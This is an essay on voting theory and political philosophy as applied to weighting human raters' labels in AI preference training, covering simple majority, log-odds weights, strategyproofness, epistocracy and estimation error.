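In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae offered an argument that does not start from equal say. He proposed judging a voting rule by how often its outcomes match what people want, as they might do when choosing a rule before they know which side they will be on. Michael Taylor proved the main theorem that year, which is that simple majority gives the members of a group the highest average chance of getting their way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2017) calls this chance a person's responsiveness.

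To see why, count the raters who get their way on a single item. With $n$ raters and an outcome of +1 or -1, the number is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(n + \text{outcome} \times \sum_i x_i\Big).$$

The number of satisfied raters is largest when the outcome has the same sign as the sum of the labels, which is how simple majority chooses. No other rule can satisfy more raters on any pattern of labels, and therefore none can do so on average, however likely each pattern is. The Rae-Taylor result therefore doesn't require independence, unlike the case for log-odds weights, and tastes can be correlated or lopsided in any way.

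According to Nakada and colleagues, the economist Marc Fleurbaey's 2008 paper *One Stake One Vote* generalized the theorem. A weighted majority maximizes the sum of people's chances of getting their way, with each person's chance multiplied by the weight of their vote. If a developer uses log-odds weights for tone, the rule is ideal for someone who thinks that satisfying Dev matters 5.4 times as much as satisfying Ana.

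Suppose that the five raters have equal stakes and independent tastes, and that each is equally likely to prefer either tone. Under the log-odds rule, Dev and Eva decide the outcome when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three decides. Dev and Eva each win half of those cases, so each gets the preferred tone 50% + 25% = 75% of the time. Ana shares their preference half the time when they agree, and is in the majority of the other three 75% of the time when they disagree. Her overall chance is therefore 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%, as is Ben's and Chloe's. Under simple majority, everyone's chance is 68.75%.

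The log-odds rule overrules a majority only when Dev and Eva agree and the other three unite against them, which happens in one case out of 16. The average chance of getting one's way therefore falls only slightly, from 68.75% to 67.5%. The transfer between people is larger. Dev and Eva gain 6.25 percentage points each, and the others lose 6.25 points each. Rules with more unequal weights lower the average further:

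| Weights in a group of five | Each favoured rater gets her way | Each other rater gets her way | Average | A majority loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (simple majority) | – | 68.75% | 68.75% | never |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 (same rule as the log-odds weights) | 75% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 6.25% of cases |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 93.75% | 56.25% | 63.75% | 25% of cases |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (dictator) | 100% | 50% | 60% | 31.25% of cases |

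However, an average does not show how evenly raters get their way. If Dev and Eva always want the opposite of what Ana, Ben and Chloe want, simple majority gives the three their way every time and the other two never, for an average of 60%. The log-odds rule always sides with Dev and Eva instead, for an average of 40%. Nakada and colleagues prove that, in a group with an odd number of members, simple majority is the only rule that keeps the average above one half whatever the distribution of preferences.

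They also show that if every pattern of preferences is possible, any weighted majority with positive weights is efficient, meaning that no other rule can improve one person's chance without reducing someone else's. Weighting people's tastes unequally is therefore not wasteful in the economist's usual sense, but it serves some people's wishes at the expense of others' and satisfies fewer people overall.

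### Dictators, controlling blocs and casting votes

Few rules with very unequal weights make one member a dictator, but the most accurate rule for the group of three with competences of 55%, 60% and 70% does. If the group uses that rule to settle matters of taste, and the members' tastes are independent and evenly split, the third member gets his way 100% of the time and the other two each get theirs 50% of the time. Under simple majority, each member would get his way 75% of the time.

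Dev and Eva are a controlling bloc, a minority that settles every question on which its members agree. When they disagree, either can lose. How much control they have depends on how similar their tastes are. If they always want the same thing and everyone else's tastes remain independent, they get their way every time under the log-odds rule, and each of the others does half the time. Under simple majority, Dev and Eva get their way 87.5% of the time and each of the others 62.5%. A developer who gives large weights to raters with the same professional training may create such a bloc without meaning to.

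Influence can be unequal even when no minority ever defeats a majority. In a group of four, one member may have a casting vote, which counts only when the group splits two against two. Nakada and colleagues mention the United States Senate and the National Diet of Japan as bodies with such a vote. If tastes are independent and evenly split, the member with the casting vote gets her way 87.5% of the time and the other three 62.5%. If a coin toss broke ties instead, all four would get their way 68.75% of the time, the same as the average with the casting vote. The two rules therefore score the same on the Rae-Taylor criterion, and only the requirement of equal say counts against the casting vote.

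Arrow's ban on dictators would allow both the casting vote and the log-odds rule for the group of five. Equal say is a much stronger condition, and anyone who objects to unequal weights for tastes will usually need to appeal to it or to the Rae-Taylor average.

Despite its name, a random dictatorship can give everyone an equal say. It picks one rater at random and uses her label. If the five raters are equally likely to be picked and their tastes are independent, each gets her way 60% of the time, less often than under simple majority. But the lottery may be fairer than a vote to a permanent minority. If Dev and Eva always oppose the other three, they get their way 40% of the time instead of never.

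Ordinary reward-model training can resemble such a lottery. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study systems that choose between two responses with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores. They assume that each person's preferences depend linearly on a fixed set of features of the responses, and that the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. On average, pooled training then has the same effect on each person's welfare as answering each question by drawing a rater at random and following her choice. Each rater's chance of being drawn equals her share of the labels. The more consistently raters choose, the closer this process comes to a random dictatorship.

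Those shares can be very unequal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries compared responses according to their own opinions rather than an external rubric. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. A developer who counted every comparison equally would therefore give the most active rater roughly ten times the influence of the median one.

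### When raters can misjudge their own interests

People can be wrong about what is good for them. Ana may pick the brisk answer and find after a month that warm answers would have helped her more. In that case there is a right answer for Ana, though it need not be right for Dev. Let $p$ now be the probability that a rater picks the answer that better serves her own interests, and let her stake $s$ be how much more she gains from that answer than from the other.

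Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, solve a closely related problem in which representatives of several countries vote on a proposal, and each vote is an imperfect guide to what the country's citizens want. If preferences are independent across countries, the rule that maximizes expected total welfare weights each vote by the country's expected net benefit from getting what its representative voted for. If 62% of citizens favour the proposal and 38% oppose it, with equal intensity, the net benefit of passing it equals the benefit to 24% of the population. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, obtain the corresponding result for individuals, with each person's weight equal to their expected gain when the group chooses the option they prefer.

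A rater who is unsure of her own interests is like a divided country. Where 62% of the citizens would gain, she has a 62% chance of gaining. The weight follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that, before a rater gives her label, either answer is equally likely to serve her better, and that she is equally reliable in both cases. If she picks A, then A serves her better with probability $p$.

2. Choosing A therefore gains her $s$ with probability $p$ and costs her $s$ with probability $1-p$. Her expected gain is $ps - (1-p)s = s(2p-1)$.

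3. If the raters' interests are independent, nobody else's label changes this estimate. The group's expected gain from choosing A rather than B is the sum

$$\sum_i s_i(2p_i - 1)x_i.$$

4. A is the better choice when the sum is positive, so the best weight for each rater is

$$w = s(2p-1).$$

If all raters know their own interests perfectly and have equal stakes, they all get the same weight and the rule is simple majority. Like the log-odds weight, this weight is zero for a rater who does no better than a coin toss. But it never exceeds her stake, while the log-odds weight grows without limit as $p$ approaches one. The table compares the two weights for raters with a stake of 1. Its last two columns show how many raters with $p = 0.6$ it takes to outvote one better rater.

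| Better rater's $p$ | Log-odds weight | Own-interest weight | Raters needed, common fact | Raters needed, own interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 12 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.998 | 18 | 5 |
| 100% | unlimited | 1 | no number is enough | 6 |

The two kinds of weight differ most for raters who are nearly certain to be right. Suppose Eva is right 99% of the time and chooses B, while five raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A. If they are all judging a dose, the chance that the five are right is only about 7%. If each is judging her own interests, Eva's label is evidence only about what is good for Eva, so each of the five still has a 60% chance of being better off with A. Choosing A gives the five a total expected gain of 5 × 0.2 = 1 and gives Eva an expected loss of 0.98. However well Eva knows her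 own interests, the group can't lose more than her stake by going against her.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that interests are independent. If the raters' interests always coincided, there would be one right answer for everyone, and the case for log-odds weights would apply. Many real questions fall between these extremes. Users who share a disability, for example, may need the same things from an AI system, so one user's label is some evidence about another's interests. Barberà and Jackson note that without independence the best rule is generally no longer a weighted majority, because the evidence one vote provides depends on all the others.

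The assumption that each answer is equally likely to be better matters just as much. Suppose that warm answers are better for 80% of people, and that raters are right about their own interests 60% of the time. A rater correctly picks the brisk answer in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases and mistakenly picks it in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, so when she picks it, there is only a 27% chance that it serves her better. The rule that maximizes expected welfare would therefore choose the warm answer even if all five raters asked for the brisk one. Most of the raters would probably consider this paternalistic, though the rule's advocates might defend it as good statistics.

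### Stakes and the egalitarian reply

Weights of $s(2p-1)$ do not give raters an equal say, even when their stakes are equal. If Dev and Eva are right about their own interests 90% of the time and Ana, Ben and Chloe 60%, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Dev and Eva together outweigh the other three by 1.6 to 0.6, so these weights produce the same decisions as log-odds weights. They raise the average chance that the outcome serves a rater's interests from 58.25% under simple majority to 59.5%, but only Dev and Eva benefit. Their chances rise from 65% to 70%, while those of Ana, Ben and Chloe, which were already lower, fall from 53.75% to 52.5%.

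Stakes can have a much stronger effect, because nothing limits their size. *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) gives the extreme example of a group in which everyone but one person is nearly indifferent, so letting that person decide alone maximizes total welfare. Its more ordinary examples include an academic department voting on a job candidate, where future colleagues in the candidate's field have far more to gain or lose than the rest, and a town choosing between two sites for a park.

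Azrieli defines the price of "one person, one vote" as the share of expected welfare that a group loses by giving everyone an equal say, where welfare is measured as the gain over a random choice. Suppose five people know their own interests and are equally likely to want either option. If two of them have a stake of 2 and the others a stake of 1, the price is about 4.5%. If one has a stake of 5 and the others a stake of 1, it is 32.5%. Azrieli proves that the price rises with the inequality of stakes when everyone has the same chance of favouring a given option and each person's stake is the same whichever option they favour. The price is lower when landslides are likely, because weighting the votes then seldom changes the result.

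An egalitarian can accept all these figures and still reject the weights. Adding up welfare treats Dev's gain as if it made up for Ana's loss, although Ana receives none of it. On the egalitarian view, Ana has a claim to influence because she is one of the people who will live with the result, and being a poor judge of her own interests doesn't weaken that claim. Azrieli quotes Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote in a 1963 Supreme Court case that political equality "can mean only one thing - one person, one vote". Barberà and Jackson themselves suggest that one might ignore differences in intensity, partly because they are hard to measure and partly because equal treatment requires it.

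Measuring $p$ is also a problem. An employer can check Eva's answers about doses against a medical reference, but someone else would have to decide what is good for Ana to measure how often she is right about her own interests. That person's opinion would then determine how much hers counts. This seems to me the better reason for equal weights here, since it applies even to a developer who cares only about total welfare.

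The egalitarian reply is less convincing when stakes differ greatly. A person who will never use an AI system has a weaker claim to shape its tone than someone who relies on it every day, and equal votes would let a nearly indifferent majority seriously harm a few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another way to protect them: maximize total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. In effect, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor, based on how badly they would fare and regardless of how good their judgment is.

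They test this on preferences estimated for 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment data. Pooled training, random dictatorship and maximizing total welfare all leave some raters worse off than they would be if the system chose between responses at random. A floor prevents this but lowers average welfare, and a higher floor lowers it more.

### Weights and honest labels

Unequal weights alone do not give raters a reason to lie. If Ana prefers A and her weight is fixed and positive, picking B can never help A win. Azrieli points out that voting honestly is therefore at least as good for her as lying, however the others vote. Economists call a rule with this property *strategyproof*. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for many questions at once. If a developer holds a separate weighted vote on each pair of responses and fixes the weights beforehand, without regard to the labels,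 raters still do best by labeling honestly.

Weights that depend on what raters report can give them a reason to misreport. If raters state their own stakes, each has a reason to exaggerate them. If a developer scores competence by agreement with the majority, Dev can build up his weight by giving the answer he expects most raters to give on questions he doesn't care about, then use that weight on the questions he does care about.

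A reward model gives raters a different opportunity for manipulation, because a label on one pair of responses also changes the scores of others. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate how much each rater values each feature of a response and then combine the estimates. One such method trains the system to maximize the raters' total welfare, and the paper uses a small example to show how a rater can manipulate it.

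Suppose Ana values only briskness and Dev only warmth. One response has half a unit of each, and another has three quarters of a unit of briskness and no warmth. With honest labels, the mixed response is worth 0.5 to each of them, so its total of 1 beats the brisk response's 0.75, all of which comes from Ana. But Ana can label as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes briskness. The mixed response then appears worthless to her, its total falls to 0.5, and the brisk response wins. Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Dev gets nothing.

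The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest rater reduces the whole group's welfare almost to zero. She pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, herself included, but is associated with the response she wants.

Ruling out all such manipulation can also greatly reduce total welfare. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that in votes with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same person or have at most two possible winners. Suppose that each of five raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and that all five share a second choice worth almost 1 to each.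 Following one person gives a total of about 1, whereas the shared second choice would give almost 5.

This theorem does not apply to separate votes on pairs of responses, because each vote has only two options. But such votes do not measure how strongly people feel, so a majority that hardly cares can still outvote a minority with a great deal at stake.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for when a developer can adjust each feature independently, so that making answers warmer does not limit how brisk they can be. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters, allowing for error in the estimates. Ana gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median depends on how many raters are above or below it, not on how far away they are. A small incentive to lie may remain because the estimates come from a limited number of comparisons.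 They prove an upper limit on this incentive, which falls by about half when each rater labels four times as many pairs.

With an odd number of raters, the median value of warmth is positive exactly when most raters give it a positive value, so in this setting the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. But the median protects against lying because it ignores exaggeration, and a median with fixed unequal weights would do the same. Concern for honesty is therefore a reason to avoid weights that raters can manipulate, but not a reason to prefer equal weights to unequal ones that a developer has fixed in advance.

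How much this matters in practice depends on the raters. Dai and Fleisig considered strategyproofness less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a set of scores rather than a single winner. The example of Ana and Dev shows that using scores does not by itself prevent manipulation, but Ana would manipulate her labels only if she cared how the finished system will talk and knew how the developer will use them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule for combining their labels, but many people who compare responses for pay may never learn that rule. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than deliberate manipulation.

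## The case for equal say even where there is a right answer

Ana may agree that only one of the two doses is correct and that Eva picks it more often than Ana does, yet still object to giving Eva more votes. Political philosophers have long debated the same objection in the case of elections. David Estlund observes in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* that modern democracies treat "one person, one vote" as an article of faith. The principle forbids giving wiser voters extra power. Some philosophers accept that certain voters are wiser than others but have tried to show that this doesn't entitle anyone to more votes.

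### Mill's plural votes

The classic case for unequal votes is in John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have two or more. He begins with two people who disagree. If the matter concerns only one of them, that person may follow his own opinion, however much wiser the other is. If it concerns both, one has to give way, and Mill asks whether it is more unjust for the person with better judgment to yield or the person with worse. In an election neither has to yield completely, because the state can count everyone's opinion and give more weight to some.

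Mill thought that people rightly feel insulted if they have no vote at all, but that only a fool would resent someone else's opinion counting for more than his. He added that even the other person's *wish* may deserve more consideration, but his argument does not support this because it concerns only the quality of people's judgment.

Mill admitted that the difficulty is finding out who is wiser. He thought this impossible between two individuals but roughly possible between large groups. He rejected wealth as a test, and since Britain had no national examination, he suggested using occupation. Employers would get more votes than labourers, and foremen more than the people they supervised, provided they had done the job for perhaps three years. Graduates and members of the professions would also qualify. He insisted that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn the extra votes by passing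 a voluntary examination.

He also held that the people with extra votes, and the class to which most of them belong, must never be able to outvote everyone else, because they could then pass laws for their own benefit. The log-odds weights for the five raters violate this condition, since Dev and Eva together outweigh the other three. To meet it, Dev and Eva together would need less weight than Ana, Ben and Chloe. If no one's vote also counted for less than Ana's, any three raters would defeat the other two, so the rule would become simple majority and accuracy would fall from 92.7% to 87.7%.

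Mill's limit reduces accuracy much less in a slightly larger group. Suppose two more raters join, each right 60% of the time, and Dev and Eva get two votes each. Together they have four of the nine votes, so the other five raters can still outvote them. If errors are independent, this group is right 92.5% of the time, compared with 86.6% under simple majority and 93.3% under the most accurate weights. Most of the benefit of weighting comes from letting Dev and Eva win with one ally rather than alone.

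Mill thought equal voting wrong in principle, even if it did no visible harm, because it would teach citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. He did not regard plural voting as a temporary measure, to be dropped once everyone had a good education.

### A right to competent decisions

A modern argument for rule by the knowledgeable, which philosophers call *epistocracy*, starts from the people who have to live with a decision. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that finds a defendant guilty without having listened to the evidence. Enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if the defendant did commit the crime, and the fact that most juries pay attention would not justify it. Brennan generalizes the example into a *competence principle*, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or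 to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people made, or that anyone made incompetently or unreasonably.

Voters choose the people who hold such powers, so Brennan concludes that voters too should have to show competence. One way is an exam on basic social science and the candidates. This is harsher than Mill's plan, because people who fail have no vote. But Brennan claims less for those who pass. He argues only that incompetent people should not have power over others, not that knowledge gives those who pass a right to rule.

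Mill's plan resembles weighting raters, and Brennan's resembles screening them, in which a company drops everyone who fails a test. Screening can waste information. If only Dev and Eva passed, the group would lose the 2.7 percentage points of accuracy that Ana, Ben and Chloe add by breaking the tie when Dev and Eva disagree.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts much of this and still rejects epistocracy. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, divides the case for it into three claims:

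1. There are standards, independent of any vote, by which some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know these standards better than others do.
3. Their knowledge justifies their having authority over others.

He thinks the first two are hard to deny but the third is a mistake, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. Estlund's reply to anyone who claims power because of their expertise is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

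Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund holds that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. A mistaken view can still qualify, but some views do not, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others. Even if the pope knows God's will, an atheist can reasonably doubt that he does, so the state may not coerce her on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund argues that any proposed group of political experts would face similar reasonable doubts.

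Estlund argues that the condition does not rule out democracy, even though people can also reasonably doubt that equal voting produces the best decisions. He says unequal voting creates an additional kind of subjection. Majority rule subjects the losing side to the majority on that decision, but a law that gives some citizens fewer votes also makes them permanently subject to those who have more. This extra power needs its own justification, and if none meets the condition, nobody should have it.

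The answer depends heavily on which doubts count as qualified, and Estlund gives no complete account of that. The 2012 article *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that he does not block every form of epistocracy. It separates expertise from authority for a different reason, that the options open to a group may depend on how the group decides. That reason does not help Ana, because the AI system has written both answers before anyone labels them.

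### The demographic objection

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund uses a common reaction to Mill as an example of a reasonable doubt about people who seem to be better judges. He grants that a population tends to govern itself better when more of its members are well educated. But it does not follow that the educated members would govern better than the whole population, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways that make their judgment worse. If most graduates come from rich families, for example, extra votes for graduates also give more weight to the blind spots of the rich. This *demographic objection* does not assume that anyone votes selfishly, since people who mean well can still misjudge lives very different from their own.

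An advocate of plural voting could give the extra votes to a selection of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that this group might still include an unusually large share of racists, which no one could realistically test for, or have some other harmful feature that nobody has thought of. He argues that this suspicion is not unreasonable, given the history of arrangements that gave some citizens more power than others. Under his acceptability condition, a reasonable suspicion is enough, and he does not have to show that it is true.

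That is a very low bar, and Brennan points out that voting-age laws do not clear it either. Someone could reasonably suspect that adults have biases that children lack, such as a willingness to leave large public debts to the next generation. Yet most people regard the voting age as at worst a minor injustice. Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that a voter exam would be unjust in the same way, but maintains that forcing the decisions of incompetent voters on people is worse. He also denies that an exam would make anyone's subjection permanent, since most people who fail could study and pass later.

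*Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), also by Brennan, separates the complaint that unequal representation is unfair in itself from the complaint that it leads to laws that harm the disadvantaged. In a later adaptation, Brennan (2020), in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, adds that existing democracies face the same problem, because rich people and ethnic majorities vote at higher rates. He ranks eight systems by how much power they give to advantaged voters. Democracy with compulsory voting comes third and plural voting seventh, so on this measure he agrees with the critics of Mill. Two forms of epistocracy come out ahead of democracy:

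- In *enlightened preference voting*, everyone votes, and the government estimates statistically what the public would want if it were fully informed, while correcting for the influence of demographic factors.
- In an *enfranchisement lottery*, the state picks citizens at random and pays them to become competent, and only those who complete the training may vote.

### Why knowledge can go with worse judgment

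Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), generalize Estlund's reasonable doubt into a point about statistics. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may have a higher average risk than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, knowledge may improve the vote of everyone who acquires it, even though knowledgeable voters are less likely than ignorant ones to choose the better candidate. This happens if whatever led them to learn about politics also distorts their judgment more than their knowledge improves it.

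Partisans may follow the news because they enjoy having their opinions confirmed. Suppose they would pick the better candidate 45% of the time if they knew nothing about the candidates, and their knowledge raises this to 55%. Suppose also that voters who care little about politics pick the better candidate 60% of the time. An examination on the candidates would then select the partisans, even though they are right less often. Giving everyone the same education would not remove this problem, because people would still differ in how much they want to learn and why.

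On this view, enlightened preference voting does not solve the problem, because the government can correct only for characteristics it has measured. The lottery solves it if everyone in a large enough random sample takes the training and then votes. The problem returns if the training ends with a test, as Ingham and Wiens find it does in Brennan's version.

Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has given a good reason to expect epistocracy to produce better decisions than democracy. They do not conclude that its decisions would be worse. Their objection is stronger than Estlund's in one respect, because they hold that the doubt is correct as well as reasonable. It is also more limited, since it does not apply to engineers choosing between two bridge designs. The other characteristics that go with engineering knowledge probably have little effect on which design an engineer picks, and a panel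 can exclude people with a conflict of interest.

### Equal status

The demographic objection would disappear if everyone knew for certain who the best judges were, but an argument from equal status would remain. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly that gives everyone an equal say publicly treats its members as equals, which makes it valuable in itself, apart from the decisions it reaches. *Democracy and Social Equality* quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who makes a similar claim about relationships generally. If two people are equals, each is presumptively entitled to an equal part in the decisions they make within the relationship. When two parents disagree about their child's medical treatment and one of them is a nurse, the other has good reason to listen to her, but she would be treating him as a subordinate if she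 claimed two votes to his one.

Equality alone does not explain why people should vote. Estlund points out that a coin toss also treats everyone equally, since nobody has any chance of affecting the outcome. Christiano's account avoids this problem, because a coin toss gives nobody a say and so can't express anyone's standing as an equal. But most people would also reject a coin toss because they expect voters to do better than chance, which suggests that they care about the quality of decisions as well as equality.

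In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares the right not to be subject to others who have more power with the right to make one's own mistakes. Adults have the right to make their own mistakes because their lives are their own, not because they run them well. Yet this right does not fully protect small children, whose judgment is too poor. Estlund asks whether the right not to be subject to others' greater power might also give way if voters were incompetent enough and a wiser group would do much better. However, a competent adult keeps the right to choose for herself even if someone else would choose better, and reasonably competent voters might have a similar claim. Estlund believes that defenders of democracy may be able to meet the challenge, but he denies that they can ignore it by saying that equality has nothing to do with competence.

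### Which arguments apply to raters

Weighting the labels does not put Ana under Eva's authority. Ana agreed to compare answers for pay, she can stop, and she doesn't have to give her own child the dose the group chooses. Estlund's acceptability condition concerns authority and coercive power, so it gives her no claim to an equal vote. Even in politics, he is not sure he would reject the greater voting power of legislators and judges. Brennan's competence principle also concerns authority and coercive power, so it gives nobody a right to have Ana excluded. Both arguments would matter more if the five raters sat on a public board that set the dose every pharmacy had to supply.

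The argument from equal status is also much weaker here, because five people who label the same items separately, and may never meet, are not deciding how they will live together. A company could still insult its raters by halving the weight of everyone from a particular country, but the insult would lie in the reason for the unequal weights. Mill required that people with less influence be able to understand the reasons for the difference and see that they are just, and that anyone be able to prove that they deserve more influence. A company that bases weights on a test of doses, explains the test and lets every rater take it would satisfy both conditions. Giving double weight to anyone with a pharmacy degree would fail the second, because a self-taught rater could never show what she knows.

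The child and the parent did not choose the raters, and they have no vote under any of these rules. They have an interest in the right dose, and equal votes among the raters would make a wrong choice more likely while still giving the parent no say. Brennan describes a doctor who chooses a drug by consulting a witch doctor. The doctor wrongs the patient by taking such a risk, even if the drug turns out to be right and the patient is free to refuse it. The doctor's duty of care does not depend on force or citizenship, and for the dose it favours unequal weights.

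The demographic objection does not depend on force or citizenship either, because it is about whether the people with more influence are right more often. It counts against weights based on credentials. If Eva has extra weight because of her degree, we need to ask what else distinguishes people who become pharmacists and whether it affects their labels. If she has it because she correctly answered 90% of a large set of dose questions with known answers, any bias that affects such answers has already lowered her score. Elections have no comparable test, since voters disagree about which candidate is the right choice.

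However, a score is informative only about questions like those in the test. Suppose Dev and Eva are right about ordinary doses 90% of the time, but right only half the time about whether a child needs medicine at all, because they recommend it too readily. If the company keeps their weights and errors remain independent, the group will be right about this question 57.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% under simple majority. Ana, Ben and Chloe alone would be right 64.8% of the time. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, makes the related criticism that Brennan confuses competent voters with trustworthy ones. For example, a pharmacist may know that a child needs no medicine and still recommend it.

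Moraro also objects that bad voting does not affect all citizens equally. The overall error rate could be low while the rate for children with kidney disease is much higher, and their parents would have a legitimate complaint even though the weights help most families. Equal votes might not help these families, so it would be better to measure how often each rater is right about such children and set separate weights for those cases. The company also could not simply give extra weight to raters who have a sick child. Estlund notes that his objection also applies to the claim that victims of injustice understand justice better than others, because their experience may have harmed their judgment in other ways.

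Eva's score gives her no extra say over how much overdose risk to accept, but Ana has no special authority on that question either, unless her own child is ill. The families who bear the risk have the strongest claim to an equal say, and they don't get one just because five paid raters have equal votes.

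## The case for equal weights on grounds of accuracy

Someone who cares only about getting the dose right may still prefer to give every label equal weight. The log-odds rule is the most accurate if the group knows each rater's competence and the raters' errors are independent. But an employer can only estimate competence, often from a short test, and raters tend to make the same mistakes. Equal weights don't require estimates of competence, so errors in those estimates can't affect them.

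### What a short test reveals

Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time, so that her correct weight is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. Her employer tests her on ten dose questions with known answers. She has a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance of getting all ten right. If she does, her measured reliability is 100%, which makes her estimated odds of being right infinite. Her weight is then infinite too, so her vote outweighs those of all raters with finite weights combined.

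In a group of five such raters, exactly one has a perfect score 34% of the time. When that happens, she alone decides under raw log-odds weights, and the group is right 80% of the time, compared with 94.2% under simple majority.

A common way to keep the weights finite is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every score. A perfect score on ten questions becomes 11 right and 1 wrong, for a weight of $\log 11$, or 2.40. This is still far above 1.39, the correct weight for a rater who is right 80% of the time. An equally good rater has a 20% chance of getting only seven right, which gives her a weight of 0.69. If three raters are all right 80% of the time and take this test, one of them outweighs the other two combined in about 39% of cases. The group's accuracy then averages about 86%, compared with 89.6% under simple majority. This is the most favourable case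 for equal weights, because the three raters are equally good.

Longer tests make the estimated weights more precise, but slowly. For a rater who answers a proportion $p$ of questions correctly, the standard error of a log-odds weight estimated from $m$ questions is roughly $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 0.79 after ten questions and 0.25 after a hundred. The log-odds rule gives the best raters the most weight, but their weights are the hardest for an employer to estimate because they make so few mistakes. A rater with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a hundred questions.

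### Choosing weights under uncertainty

Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for every possible set of competences when the group has to estimate them. They compare three weights for a rater who got $k$ out of $m$ test questions right:

- The raw log-odds weight is $\log\frac{k}{m-k}$.
- A more cautious weight is $\frac{k}{m} - \frac{1}{2}$, which can never exceed one half.
- The Bayesian weight is $\log\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express what the employer believed about the rater before the test. Setting both to 1 treats every competence from 0% to 100% as equally likely and gives the repair described above.

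The cautious weight is half of $2p-1$, which is the weight for raters who judge their own interests and have equal stakes. Both weights limit each rater's influence in the same way. The limit protects the group from a rater who scored well by luck, but it keeps the group from making full use of a rater who really is almost infallible.

Two simulations tested the weights in groups of five. The first used the competences for which the cautious weights lose the most accuracy. On very short tests the Bayesian weights did best and the raw weights worst, but the raw weights overtook the other two at about 13 questions per rater. In the second simulation, competences were equally likely to take any value from 0% to 100%. The Bayesian weights did best throughout, and the raw weights did not overtake the cautious ones until about 60 questions.

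Simple majority was not the most accurate method in either simulation. In the second, it was right only half the time, because raters with accuracy below 50% were as common as raters with accuracy above it. Few labelling projects have raters that bad, so this result is weak evidence of how equal weights would perform in practice.

The Bayesian formula is also a better way to correct for short tests. An employer whose raters are usually right about 80% of the time could start each with 16 imaginary right answers and 4 imaginary wrong ones. A perfect score on ten questions then gives a weight of 1.87, and a score of five gives 0.85 instead of zero. In the group of three equally good raters, one would outweigh the other two in fewer than 1% of cases, so the group would almost always follow the majority. As the test gets longer, the real answers outnumber the imaginary ones and the weights approach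 the true log-odds. Estimation error is therefore a reason to move the weights closer together, but it supports exactly equal weights only when the employer has no useful information about who is better.

### When only the ranking is known

An employer may know who the better raters are without knowing how much better. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, study this case on the assumption that everyone is right more than half the time. One of their rules is to count the votes from the best rater to the worst and pick the answer that has the largest lead at any point in the count. Suppose Eva and Dev rank first and second and choose B, while the other three choose A. B leads by two after the first two votes, and A never leads by more than one, so B wins. The rule minimizes how strongly the labels could favour the rejected answer in the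 worst case, across all competences that fit the ranking.

If the group has to use fixed weights, the best ones by this standard give one vote to each of roughly the top two thirds of raters and none to the rest. That means three raters vote in a group of five, or 67 in a group of 100.

The ranking contains most of the useful information. One simulation used ten raters whose competences lay between 50% and 70%. The log-odds rule with known competences was right 76.7% of the time, the running-count rule 76.1%, and simple majority, with ties broken against the lowest-ranked rater, 74.6%.

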